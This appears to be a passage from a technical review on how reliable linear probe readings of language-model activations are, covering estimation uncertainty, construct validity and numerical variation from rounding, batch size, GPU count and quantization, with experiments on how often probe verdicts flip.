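s(x) = w(D)·h(x, C) + b(D)

where x is the text, C is the serving configuration (the hardware, software, number format and batch size with which someone runs the model) and D is everything that went into building the probe, including its training examples. If a change of C moves the activation by Δh, the score moves by w·Δh. If someone rebuilds the probe and gets w′ and b′, the score moves by (w′ − w)·h + (b′ − b). A single reading reveals neither amount.

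*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues on such grounds that interpretability methods, including probes, are statistical estimators, so researchers should report how uncertain their findings are. They could do this with a confidence set, a range of answers compatible with the data. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

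Other papers identify specific sources of uncertainty. *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, which studies numerical differences, recommends that researchers report the serving configuration with their results. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) analyses how the concept direction varies with the random examples used as negatives.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) points to a less obvious decision, the choice of prompts. To find out whether a model recognises a test, researchers often take its average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract its average on prompts that sound like ordinary use. Countless prompts announce an evaluation, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. It also has no rule for choosing among texts that express fairness.

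Noël borrows a tool from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement that treats such choices as sources of variance. For a comparison between models, the reliability of the score is

V_model / (V_model + V_wording/k + V_items/n + V_rest/(kn))

V_model is the variance due to stable differences between models. V_wording is the variance that arises because different wordings favour different models, V_items is the equivalent for blocks of test items, and V_rest is what remains. The researcher averages over k wordings and n blocks. Suppose V_model is 1, V_wording is 4, V_items is 1 and V_rest is zero. With one wording and one block, reliability is 1/6, or 0.17. Using a hundred blocks raises it only to 0.20, because more test data narrows the error bars without reducing the variance due to wording. Using twenty wordings and a hundred blocks raises it to 0.83.

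An error range means little unless we know what was allowed to vary. For example, a fairness reading of 0.5 might change by 0.01 with a different batch size and by 0.3, on the same scale, with a probe built from a different set of examples. If the threshold is 0.35, changing the example set could reverse the verdict, but changing the batch size would not.

### A repeatable reading of the wrong thing

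Narrowing the range helps only if the probe responds to the concept it is meant to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with language models, states, "Reliability is necessary, but without construct validity it is empty."

A probe can follow wording or a topic instead of its concept, like the security probe that tracks mentions of police and locks. A fairness probe could also respond to a real representation of fairness that the model computes while processing the text but doesn't use afterward. Its reading would then be correct about the text but uninformative about the model's decisions.

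In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that probes for harmful requests mainly learn "superficial patterns", such as typical phrasing and alarming words, rather than harmfulness itself. Steering experiments address another possibility, that a probe reads a trace the network does not use, and this has a longer literature. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what to infer from the mere presence of information in a network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes the same view.

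Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how ordinary fitting can favour directions that the model does not use. They study regression probes and split the activations into uncorrelated directions of variation. The probe's weight on each direction is

c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance with the label, v is the variance of the activations along that direction, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has c = 0.5 and v = 1, and another has c = 0.001 and v = 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction in which the activations hardly vary. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

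The small covariance may be sampling noise, which a new sample would reveal. But Emneby and colleagues point out that a covariance can also persist across samples without the network using that direction. An independent team could then rebuild the probe, get the same weights and repeat the mistake. To avoid this, Emneby and colleagues try a range of penalty strengths and keep the one whose direction works best when they intervene on the activations.

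### Where the views fit together and where they do not

Much of the disagreement disappears when each claim is stated with its conditions. Girrbach and colleagues claim determinism only for fixed inputs, so scores can still change when the activations or the weights change. *From Prompts to Constructs* calls reliability necessary, so its argument does not justify ignoring repeatability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which includes variation across seeds and datasets, from the mistake of measuring something other than what the claim is about.

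Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) combines measurement and estimation in one definition. A reading counts as a measurement only if the researcher states four things: the population of inputs, the unit, evidence from prior checks that the numbers reflect the model's response, and, for comparisons across stages of training, the smallest change the reading can resolve. Wilam writes about the activations of individual neurons and presents the method as an alternative to probes, because a probe places a second trained model between the researcher and the model being studied. Someone who builds a value probe could still state the same four things.

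The three views still conflict over what it means when two probes with the same name disagree. If the saved weights define the instrument, the probes are two different instruments, and neither is wrong. If the weights estimate a direction in the model, the disagreement shows how large the error is. If what matters is whether a probe measures the concept it is named after, even perfect agreement wouldn't settle that, since both probes could follow the same misleading cue. There may also be no single direction to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a problem non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and recommends reporting all of them.

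### Five questions that evidence can answer

Running one saved probe on the same texts under different serving configurations tests whether a text always gets the same score. Identical scores, or shifts far smaller than the margins, would support treating a reading as a fixed measurement. Changed verdicts would show that it needs an error range. The results have to be compared text by text, because two runs can be equally accurate and still disagree. If one run misjudges only texts A and B out of a hundred and another misjudges only C and D, both are 98 percent accurate, but they disagree on four texts. The texts must also be the same in every run, which is not guaranteed when the model is writing them.

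A probe can be tested by rebuilding it from the published description with new examples, then measuring the angle between the old and new directions and the share of verdicts that change. Close agreement would suggest that the saved weights don't just reflect one dataset, while large differences would favour the estimate view. Drawing the new examples from the same generator is an easy test. Noël makes a harder one possible by holding the task text fixed and varying only the prompt around it.

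**Does the probe perform as well on new text or another model?** Wang and colleagues reason that a probe for a stable notion of harmfulness should not deteriorate sharply on unfamiliar data. A sharp drop is therefore evidence against the label "harmfulness", though it matters which metric falls. If accuracy falls but AUROC does not, the probe still ranks the texts correctly and the threshold is probably wrong. If AUROC falls too, the direction itself separates the texts less well. Researchers normally have to refit the weights for a different model because the two models' activations do not share coordinates, so this tests the method of building the probe rather than the saved probe.

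**What does a stable reading mean?** Tests of meaning have to set the concept against its rivals:

- To test for wording, Wang and colleagues keep the grammar of a harmful request and replace its content, so that "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should change its verdict.
- To find out what a meaningless direction would score, Noël keeps the whole procedure and randomly reverses the sign of each difference between paired examples. A real probe should clearly beat the results.
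- To test whether a probe tracks a state in the model's own responses, Martorell and Bianchi instruct a model to express that state, remove the instruction and read the probe on the response. They also steer the model and ask an outside judge which response shows more of the state.

Success on all of these would strengthen the claim that the probe measures what its label names. Establishing whether the model uses the direction is harder for values than for facts. Emneby and colleagues work with quantities such as a person's year of birth, where they know what the output should be after an intervention, but nobody knows exactly how an answer should change when a model's representation of fairness rises by one unit.

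How good a probe reading must be depends on the decision it is used for. For choosing which of 10,000 texts a person should read first, a probe that takes little compute may only need to beat random selection, and an occasional changed verdict does little harm. For rejecting a job application without review, the error range would have to be small compared with the margin, and there would have to be good evidence that the probe measures what its label describes. Useful evidence includes how many false alarms and misses occur when positive cases are as common as they are in practice, the consequences of each, and how the best alternative performs on the same texts.

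## Why the same text can produce different activations

When a saved probe's readings vary, almost all of the variation comes from the text or the activations, not from the probe's formula.

The text can vary if the model writes it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a program samples a token. The program lays the probabilities of the candidate tokens end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range, and outputs the token whose interval contains the number. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the third token covers the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, so the number 0.45 selects it. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. The model may also receive more than the visible text, such as retrieved documents or hidden instructions. If these change, the model's input changes even when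 the visible text stays the same.

Scoring a finished text, such as a job application, with a probe involves no randomness of this kind. The activations can still differ between runs because computers round numbers, and the rounded result can depend on the order of operations. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and each layer passes its rounding errors on to the next. The probe adds only a few thousand multiplications, which a program can easily do with high precision and in a fixed order.

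### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store these numbers in floating-point formats, which resemble scientific notation but use powers of two instead of ten. The mantissa holds the significant digits, and its length determines how close together the numbers the format can represent are.

| Format | Total bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 256 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
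| float32 | 32 | 23 | about 0.00003 |
| float16 | 16 | 10 | 0.25 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

Language models commonly run in bfloat16, which covers about the same range as float32 in half the memory. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 in this format. The sum of 256 and 1 is 257, which lies halfway between the representable numbers 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties rounds this to 256, and adding the second 1 gives 256 again. But if the program adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258, so the result depends on the order of addition.

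In float32, both orders give 258. Float32 reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders changes the final bits of the float32 sum.

Unlike the example with 256, real models commonly keep running totals in float32 even when they use a 16-bit format, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). But the program usually rounds the finished total back to 16 bits, which can magnify a tiny difference. In bfloat16, 256.9999 rounds to 256 and 257.0001 rounds to 258, and the next layer starts from the rounded numbers.

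### How batch size changes the order

A server usually processes several texts together, as a batch, to keep its graphics processors (GPUs) busy. A GPU carries out operations such as matrix multiplication by running small programs called kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a kernel can add the same numbers differently in different batches. Suppose that processing a text involves adding four numbers, and that the GPU has two processing units.

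1. If the text is alone in the batch, there is only one row of numbers to add. To use both units, the kernel splits the row, so that the total is (a + b) + (c + d).
2. If the batch contains four texts, there are four rows. Each unit can take two whole rows and add each from left to right, so the total for the first text is ((a + b) + c) + d.

In bfloat16, adding 256, 1, 1 and 1 as (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) gives 258, while adding them from left to right gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256. The exact sum is 259. The other three texts in the batch contribute nothing to this sum, but their presence changes the order of addition and therefore the result.

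Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the GPU's units finish, but the computation that takes a language model from tokens to output normally contains none of them. This unpredictable order was a popular explanation for varying model outputs. Horace He tested it for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by running the same matrix multiplication in bfloat16 a thousand times, and the results were identical to the last bit.

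These kernels are therefore deterministic, in that the same batch gives the same result, but they are not batch-invariant, because a text's result can change with the size of the batch. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so the variation looks random to the user. Thinking Machines Lab considers this dependence on batch size the main reason that hosted models give varying answers at a temperature of zero, the setting for greedy decoding.

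Splitting up a single text has a similar effect. When a model computes the activation for one token, an operation called attention sums information from the earlier tokens. Servers keep intermediate results for those tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32 and treats cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks. The grouping changes the order of addition, so a text whose opening is already cached can get slightly different activations from the same text processed all at once.

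### Other sources of variation

Large models often run on several GPUs using tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. In some layers, each GPU computes part of a sum, and the GPUs then add their partial results. Going from two GPUs to four changes the number of partial results and therefore the order of addition. Batch-invariant kernels on each GPU cannot prevent that change. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs, the outputs differed across all four set-ups.

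The type of GPU also affects the activations, because different generations have different instructions for multiplying matrices. Software library versions affect them too, because different versions may contain different kernels for the same operation.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this routing need not be random. But if two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the token passes through. Different weights are then applied, and the token's activation can change by much more than a rounding error. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adds that when experts have limited capacity, a token's route can also depend on the other texts in the batch.

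Quantization stores a model's weights or cached values in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, to save memory. Unlike batch size, quantization changes the numbers the computation starts from. A 4-bit copy of a model can be deterministic and still produce different activations from the original on every text.

Two programs that run the same weights in the same format can produce different activations. Karvonen and colleagues compared two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's implementation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the largest differences were about as large as those from storing the cache in 8 bits. This is a reason for caution when fitting a probe with one program and using it with the other.

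### What researchers measured in model outputs

Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

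Yuan and colleagues varied more of the serving configuration. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32.

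The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems, since each problem in that set is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was only 1.04 points. The texts varied much more than the accuracy did. Over 90 percent of this model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in float32.

The answers start to diverge where two candidates for the next word have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another configuration, "have" was slightly ahead, with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". Once the model picks a different word, it continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ greatly. Long answers contain more of these near-ties, which helps explain why the models that write out long reasoning were the least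 stable.

A finished text has no such feedback because its tokens are fixed. The more relevant evidence for probes comes from *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026), which compared token probabilities only up to the first point where any two answers diverged. It ran each configuration 50 times in bfloat16, using four models, four types of processor and batches of 2 to 16 texts. The other texts in each batch were random exam questions.

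About 90 percent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. Most of that 90 percent were close to zero and had little room to vary, so the figure is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied far more.

The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, which varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. The difference comes from converting logits to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the conversion is the sigmoid function. If the gap between their logits grows by 0.1, a probability of 50 percent rises to 52.5 percent, but one of 99 percent rises only to 99.09 percent. A logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final activation, much like a probe's raw score. Very high or low raw scores should therefore be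 no more stable than middling ones, although their sigmoid outputs will vary less.

Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. The results may conflict because Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and changed the other texts in the batch. Until someone varies both the number of GPUs and the other texts in the same experiment, neither result is a good basis for choosing a batch size.

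### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy deals with some of these sources and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | What it holds constant | What can still change the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | The random draws used in sampling | Every source of rounding differences |
| Deterministic mode | The result of repeating an identical computation | Batch size, hardware, software versions |
| Batch-invariant kernels | The order of addition at every batch size | Number and type of GPUs, number format, software versions |
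| Float32 | Nothing exactly, but it makes rounding errors much smaller | The same changes as before, by smaller amounts |
| Pinned software and hardware | Versions, number format, number and type of GPUs | Batch size, splitting and caching |

**Fixed seeds** add almost no work. They make no difference for a finished text, and a sampled text can still change between runs with the same seed. In the example with four tokens, the third token's interval ends at 0.6. If the draw is 0.5999 and a rounding difference moves that end to 0.5998, the program outputs the fourth token instead of the third.

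**Deterministic modes** in software such as PyTorch replace operations that can give different results when repeated, or stop with an error if no replacement exists. Thinking Machines Lab found that such operations are mostly absent from language models, and Yuan and colleagues accordingly warn that outputs can still vary with these modes switched on.

**Batch-invariant kernels** always split the work the same way, even when another way would be faster. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a single GPU, they increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, another program for serving models, and recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging. The slowdown can be larger on busy servers. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of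 up to 74 percent in tokens processed per second. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could slow every request in its batch, lowering total output by 56 percent.

Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method called CoRun. Most ordinary kernels give a text the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and, when generating answers, fills the batch up to a fixed size, such as 256, with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of batch-invariant kernels, although it was slower with only one active request and more than 64 slots. Scoring finished texts with a probe requires only the first step, which means running each text alone and always splitting long texts at the same points. The results are still guaranteed to match only with the same hardware, software,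 number format and number of GPUs.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues make the result independent of the number of GPUs. Their kernels add numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, in a fixed tree. Four numbers are always added as (a + b) + (c + d), whether one GPU holds all four or two GPUs hold two each.

Float32 needs about twice the memory and time of bfloat16, according to Yuan and colleagues. As a compromise, they propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 but converts them to float32 for each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged. Switching to float32 only for testing measures the stability of the float32 activations, so it doesn't show how much the activations vary in everyday use if the model normally runs in bfloat16.

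Pinning the software and hardware is easy at first, but it rules out upgrades, including ones that fix bugs. Most users of a hosted model can't do it at all. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers accept a seed but promise only to try to repeat an output, since the systems behind the service can change.

### Checking a computation within a tolerance

Two parties who run the same computation on different equipment often can't expect exactly equal results. For example, a customer who pays for a model in bfloat16 may want to know whether the provider secretly runs a 4-bit copy. If the customer repeats the computation and gets different numbers, the cause could be either a 4-bit copy or ordinary rounding differences between the two machines.

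To address this, Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on two types of GPU, with one or four GPUs, and used the differences between the results to set a tolerance. A provider whose results fall outside that tolerance probably changed something important.

The first method uses only the provider's text. Many programs sample by adding seeded random noise to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The customer repeats this with the same seed and compares the provider's token with their own. If the customer's token has a total of 5.2 and the provider's has 5.1, rounding could explain the gap of 0.1, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest configurations, so a single token provides little evidence. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens identified a 4-bit model almost perfectly.

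The second method does the same with only two tokens by comparing activations. A full activation contains several thousand numbers, and sending one for every token would require a lot of data, so both parties use the same random matrix to reduce each activation to a short list of numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the activation, like the score of a probe with random weights. The distance between the two lists indicates how far apart the activations are. A match shows that the activations fit the text, but not that the model generated it, since a provider could run the correct model on text from elsewhere.

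The tolerance depends on which configurations count as honest, and allowing more configurations means missing more small errors. Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face's implementation out of their main comparison because its differences for Qwen3-30B-A3B were too large. Even without it, the pooled differences for that model were wide enough to hide a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The method detected the change when both parties used the same type of GPU and the same software.

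### The argument against full determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that making inference deterministic is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 2 percent of attempts at a prompt, a test that always selects the most likely answer may never find it. They would prioritize two weaker goals over bitwise determinism, where every bit is the same. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different answers stay the same, and semantic stability means that the meaning stays the same.

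This is a strong argument against testing a model on one answer per prompt, including when a probe scores the model's own answers. It is a much weaker argument against removing rounding differences, because SGLang's deterministic mode still allows sampling. A researcher can use a hundred seeds to get a hundred varied answers and reproduce each of them later. When a probe reads a finished text, the model generates no answers, so removing rounding differences can't hide variation among them.

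The objection partly applies to rounding, because a researcher who always uses one configuration and gets identical activations each time cannot tell how much they would change on another. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars where the budget allows, and float32 for a single run without sampling. The equivalent for activations is to compare several serving configurations and reserve the batch-invariant kernels for tracking down bugs.

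## How much numerical differences change probe readings

If a new batch size or number format changes a text's activation from h to h + δ, a saved probe's score changes by w·δ. The verdict flips only if this change moves the score towards the threshold by more than the margin.

### How far rounding can move a score

The score changes most when δ lies along the probe direction, in which case the change is the length of w times the length of δ. If a random δ is equally likely to point in any direction, the part of it along the probe direction is typically 1/√d of its length, where d is the number of dimensions. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical change is 1/64 of the largest possible one.

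A new batch size in bfloat16 changes an activation by roughly one percent, so an activation of length 100 would change by a δ of length 1. If w has length 0.94, as in the first worked example, the score could change by up to 0.94, which is more than that example's margin of 0.5, but the typical change is only about 0.015. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves more generally that noise in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the distance to the boundary before it changes a linear classifier's predicted class.

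The number of flips also depends on how many texts score close to the threshold. As a rough formula,

flip rate ≈ (share of texts per unit of score near the threshold) × (average size of w·δ)

Suppose 1 percent of texts score within 0.05 of the threshold on either side, a window 0.1 wide. An average score change of 0.015 is 15 percent of that width, so it would flip about 0.15 percent of all verdicts.

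The factor of 1/64 may be too low, because real rounding noise isn't equally strong in all directions. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Alizishaan Khatri measured the noise along the 50 directions in which activations vary most from text to text. Directions with more variation generally had more noise, with a typical rank correlation of 0.88. This is plausible, since rounding errors grow with the size of the number being rounded. Khatri also estimated that activations spread over only 1 to 183 effective dimensions, depending on the model and layer, which is far fewer than 4,096. If the noise were spread over 100 dimensions and the probe direction lay among them, the typical change would be a tenth of the maximum, or 0.094 in the example.

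Probe directions with a larger w·δ do not necessarily produce more flips, because scores also differ more between texts along these directions, which tends to widen the margins. If the noise were one percent of the activations' spread in every direction, any probe's readings would move by about one percent of their own spread.

### A test with 768 probes

Khatri measured the effect on the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model processed the same texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16, and in float32, bfloat16 and float16. The probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and text messages as spam or ordinary. After reading each text, the model generated 20 tokens with greedy decoding. Khatri recorded activations at four depths for the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

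A third of the probes were logistic regressions and the rest were small neural networks. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one number format at a batch size of 4, then applied it unchanged to the other configurations.

In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the activations at the last prompt token by a median of 1.3 percent of their length in Llama, 1.0 percent in Qwen and 0.5 percent in Gemma. In float16 the differences were about eight times smaller, which matches its three extra mantissa bits (2³ = 8). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports the same factor of eight in the logits of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In float32, nearly all of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations were identical to the last bit.

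In Gemma, changing the batch size moved bfloat16 activations slightly more than converting from float32 to bfloat16 did. Matching the number format but not the batch size may therefore leave the larger difference in place.

Numerical differences hardly affected the probes at the prompt. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and it stayed exactly the same in 74 percent of them. When Khatri compared individual verdicts, 0.076 percent had flipped. Changing only the batch size flipped 0.143 percent of verdicts in bfloat16 and 0.018 percent in float16. The bfloat16 rate is again about eight times the float16 rate, as the formula predicts if the flip rate is proportional to the noise, but the float16 rate is based on only about six flips.

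When only the batch size varied in float32, none of the 201,960 verdicts flipped, including those on generated tokens. These verdicts come from only 1,870 texts, each counted 108 times across models, batch sizes, probe types and positions, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. For two of the three models, the prompt activations were practically identical, so verdicts on them could not have flipped. The result is good evidence that float32 works for auditing on this hardware, but other hardware may use kernels that behave differently.

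### Why accuracy can stay the same while verdicts change

Two runs can have equal accuracy and still disagree about particular texts:

| Text | Correct answer | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | **no** |
| C | no | yes | **no** |
| D | no | no | no |
| E | yes | no | no |

Both runs get three of the five texts right, but two verdicts differ. Run 2 corrects the mistake on text C and makes a new one on text B. With two possible verdicts, every flip either corrects a mistake or creates one, so for n texts

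change in accuracy = (corrected − spoiled) / n

flip rate = (corrected + spoiled) / n

In Khatri's test, 2.76 percent of verdicts flipped at generated token 20, but accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 points. The flips went almost equally in both directions, with 6,671 from the first class to the second and 6,813 the other way.

Accuracy is an even poorer measure of flips on a larger test set. If 28 of 1,000 verdicts flip at random, the numbers of corrections and new mistakes typically differ by about four, which changes accuracy by 0.4 points. At the same flip rate, 2,800 of 100,000 verdicts flip and the numbers typically differ by about 42, which changes accuracy by only 0.04 points.

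AUROC can similarly miss changes in individual decisions. It moved by at most 0.05 points on average in Khatri's test, since texts that swap places near the threshold barely affect the overall order. Even when AUROC is this stable, a probe could reject someone's application in one run and accept it in another.

The same cancellation occurs in the answers that models write. In *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters answered 3,380 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Compared with one reference run, storing the model's cached values in 8 bits turned 63 wrong answers into right ones and 61 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changed, although 124 questions had a different outcome.

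### Why the model's next word is less stable than the verdict

Numerical noise changes a probe's verdict much less often than it changes the model's next token, even though both can be computed from the same activation. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16, 0.14 percent of probe verdicts at the prompt flipped, while the first token changed in 2.1 percent of cases, about 15 times as often.

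The reason is again the margin. A probe compares one score with one threshold, and if it separates its two classes well, few texts score near that threshold. The model chooses the highest of more than 100,000 logits, and the margin of that choice, the gap between the top two logits, is often very small.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16 on each text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 next-token choices. Only 62 changed, all among the 1,405 with a gap below 0.05.

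### Fixed text and generated text

Changing the batch size in bfloat16 gave 25 percent of the texts a different token at position 20, because each new token affects the ones after it. This happened to 3.6 percent of the texts in float16 and to none in float32.

Khatri separated cases where the generated tokens matched from cases where they had diverged. The table combines all changes of batch size and number format.

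| Position the probe reads | Flipped, all texts | Flipped, tokens matched | Flipped, tokens diverged | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

When the tokens match, the flip rate stays close to 0.1 percent at every position. The overall rate rises because some of the texts diverge. At token 20, about a fifth of the comparisons involved diverged texts, and their flip rate of 12.87 percent accounts for nearly all of the overall 2.76 percent. Even the 0.15 percent rate for matching tokens may include some flips caused by differences in text, because Khatri compared tokens only at the four positions.

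Once texts had diverged, the flip rate at token 20 was between 12.5 and 15.8 percent, whatever had caused the divergence. The serving configuration mostly determined how often the text diverged. Longer answers diverge more often, so 2.76 percent is not a general rate for generated text.

In Khatri's experiment, the correct label depended only on the prompt. A positive film review stayed positive however the model continued it, so when two verdicts differed, one was wrong. But if a fairness probe scores the model's own answer, and one run produces a fair answer and another an unfair one, the verdicts should differ and both may be right. The flip rate then measures variation in the model's behaviour as well as the probe's errors.

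Someone who scores finished job applications or essays can therefore expect far fewer flips than someone who monitors a model's answers as it writes them. Khatri suggests three remedies for generated text:

1. **Make the generation batch-invariant.** In Rane's tests, batch-invariant kernels eliminated every difference caused by restarting the program, reordering the requests or using features such as caching. They slowed generation by only about 4 percent, far less than the slowdowns reported for earlier systems, though this was a rough measurement with one model on one GPU.
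2. **Process the finished text again before probing it.** The user saves the answer, runs it through the model in a fixed configuration and scores the new activations. This gives a repeatable reading of that particular answer, but the model may still write a different one next time. Because caching can change the activations, a point that *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) also makes, the training activations should come from the same procedure as the ones that the probe later scores.
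3. **Measure the flip rate in one's own system.** This requires no labels, because it only compares verdicts with each other. Two runs are too few, however. When Rane restarted an unchanged configuration, the number of graded answers that differed ranged from 25 to 62, depending on which two of the three runs he compared. Rane recommends at least three runs, including some with the requests in a different order.

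The test texts should also vary in length, because batch size can affect the results at some lengths and not at others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that changing the batch size had no effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct at 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it altered the gap between the top two logits in more than half of the choices for batches of 8 and 16. The kernels happened to add in the same order across batch sizes at 512 tokens but not at 384.

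### When the number format fails

Gemma-3-4B had a much more serious problem than rounding in float16. Some of its activations exceed 65,504, the largest number float16 can represent, and further calculations with these values produced NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. Every activation Khatri recorded from the middle and later layers in float16 was NaN, and so were all the logits. Khatri excluded all of Gemma's float16 results, which reduced the number of probes from 864 to 768. Gemma worked normally in bfloat16, which has about the same range as float32.

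A probe that receives NaN also returns NaN. In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is greater than a threshold gives "false", so a simple program would record a "no" for every text, on every run, without an error message. A program should therefore check that the activations are finite before scoring them, and give no verdict if they are not.

### Quantized weights and larger models

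Khatri kept the models' weights at 16 or 32 bits. Storing them in 4 bits changes the activations much more. *DECK* (2026) compared final-layer activations in 4-bit and float16 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found an average cosine similarity of 0.98. If two vectors of equal length have that similarity, the distance between them is 20 percent of their length. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 produces a distance of about 1 percent.

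The change from quantization is also systematic. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier predicted from the final token's activation whether a model was running in 16, 8 or 4 bits, with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Khatri found no consistent drift when the batch size changed. A shift shared by all activations changes the probe's scores only if part of it lies along the probe's weight vector w. In that case, all the scores rise or fall together, and most flips go the same way.

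AUROC cannot detect a shift that adds the same amount to every score, because the order of the texts stays the same. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) showed this with artificial scores. After such a shift, AUROC was unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5 to 55 percent. For a large shift, choosing a new threshold recovered 91 percent of the lost accuracy.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed a similar failure in real models. They set a probe's threshold to flag about 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case the probe flagged 15 percent of harmless prompts, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of their main comparisons. A probe's verdicts can therefore change even when its AUROC is stable. These updates changed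 the model far more than rounding does, so the result is only weak evidence of how often quantization causes this problem.

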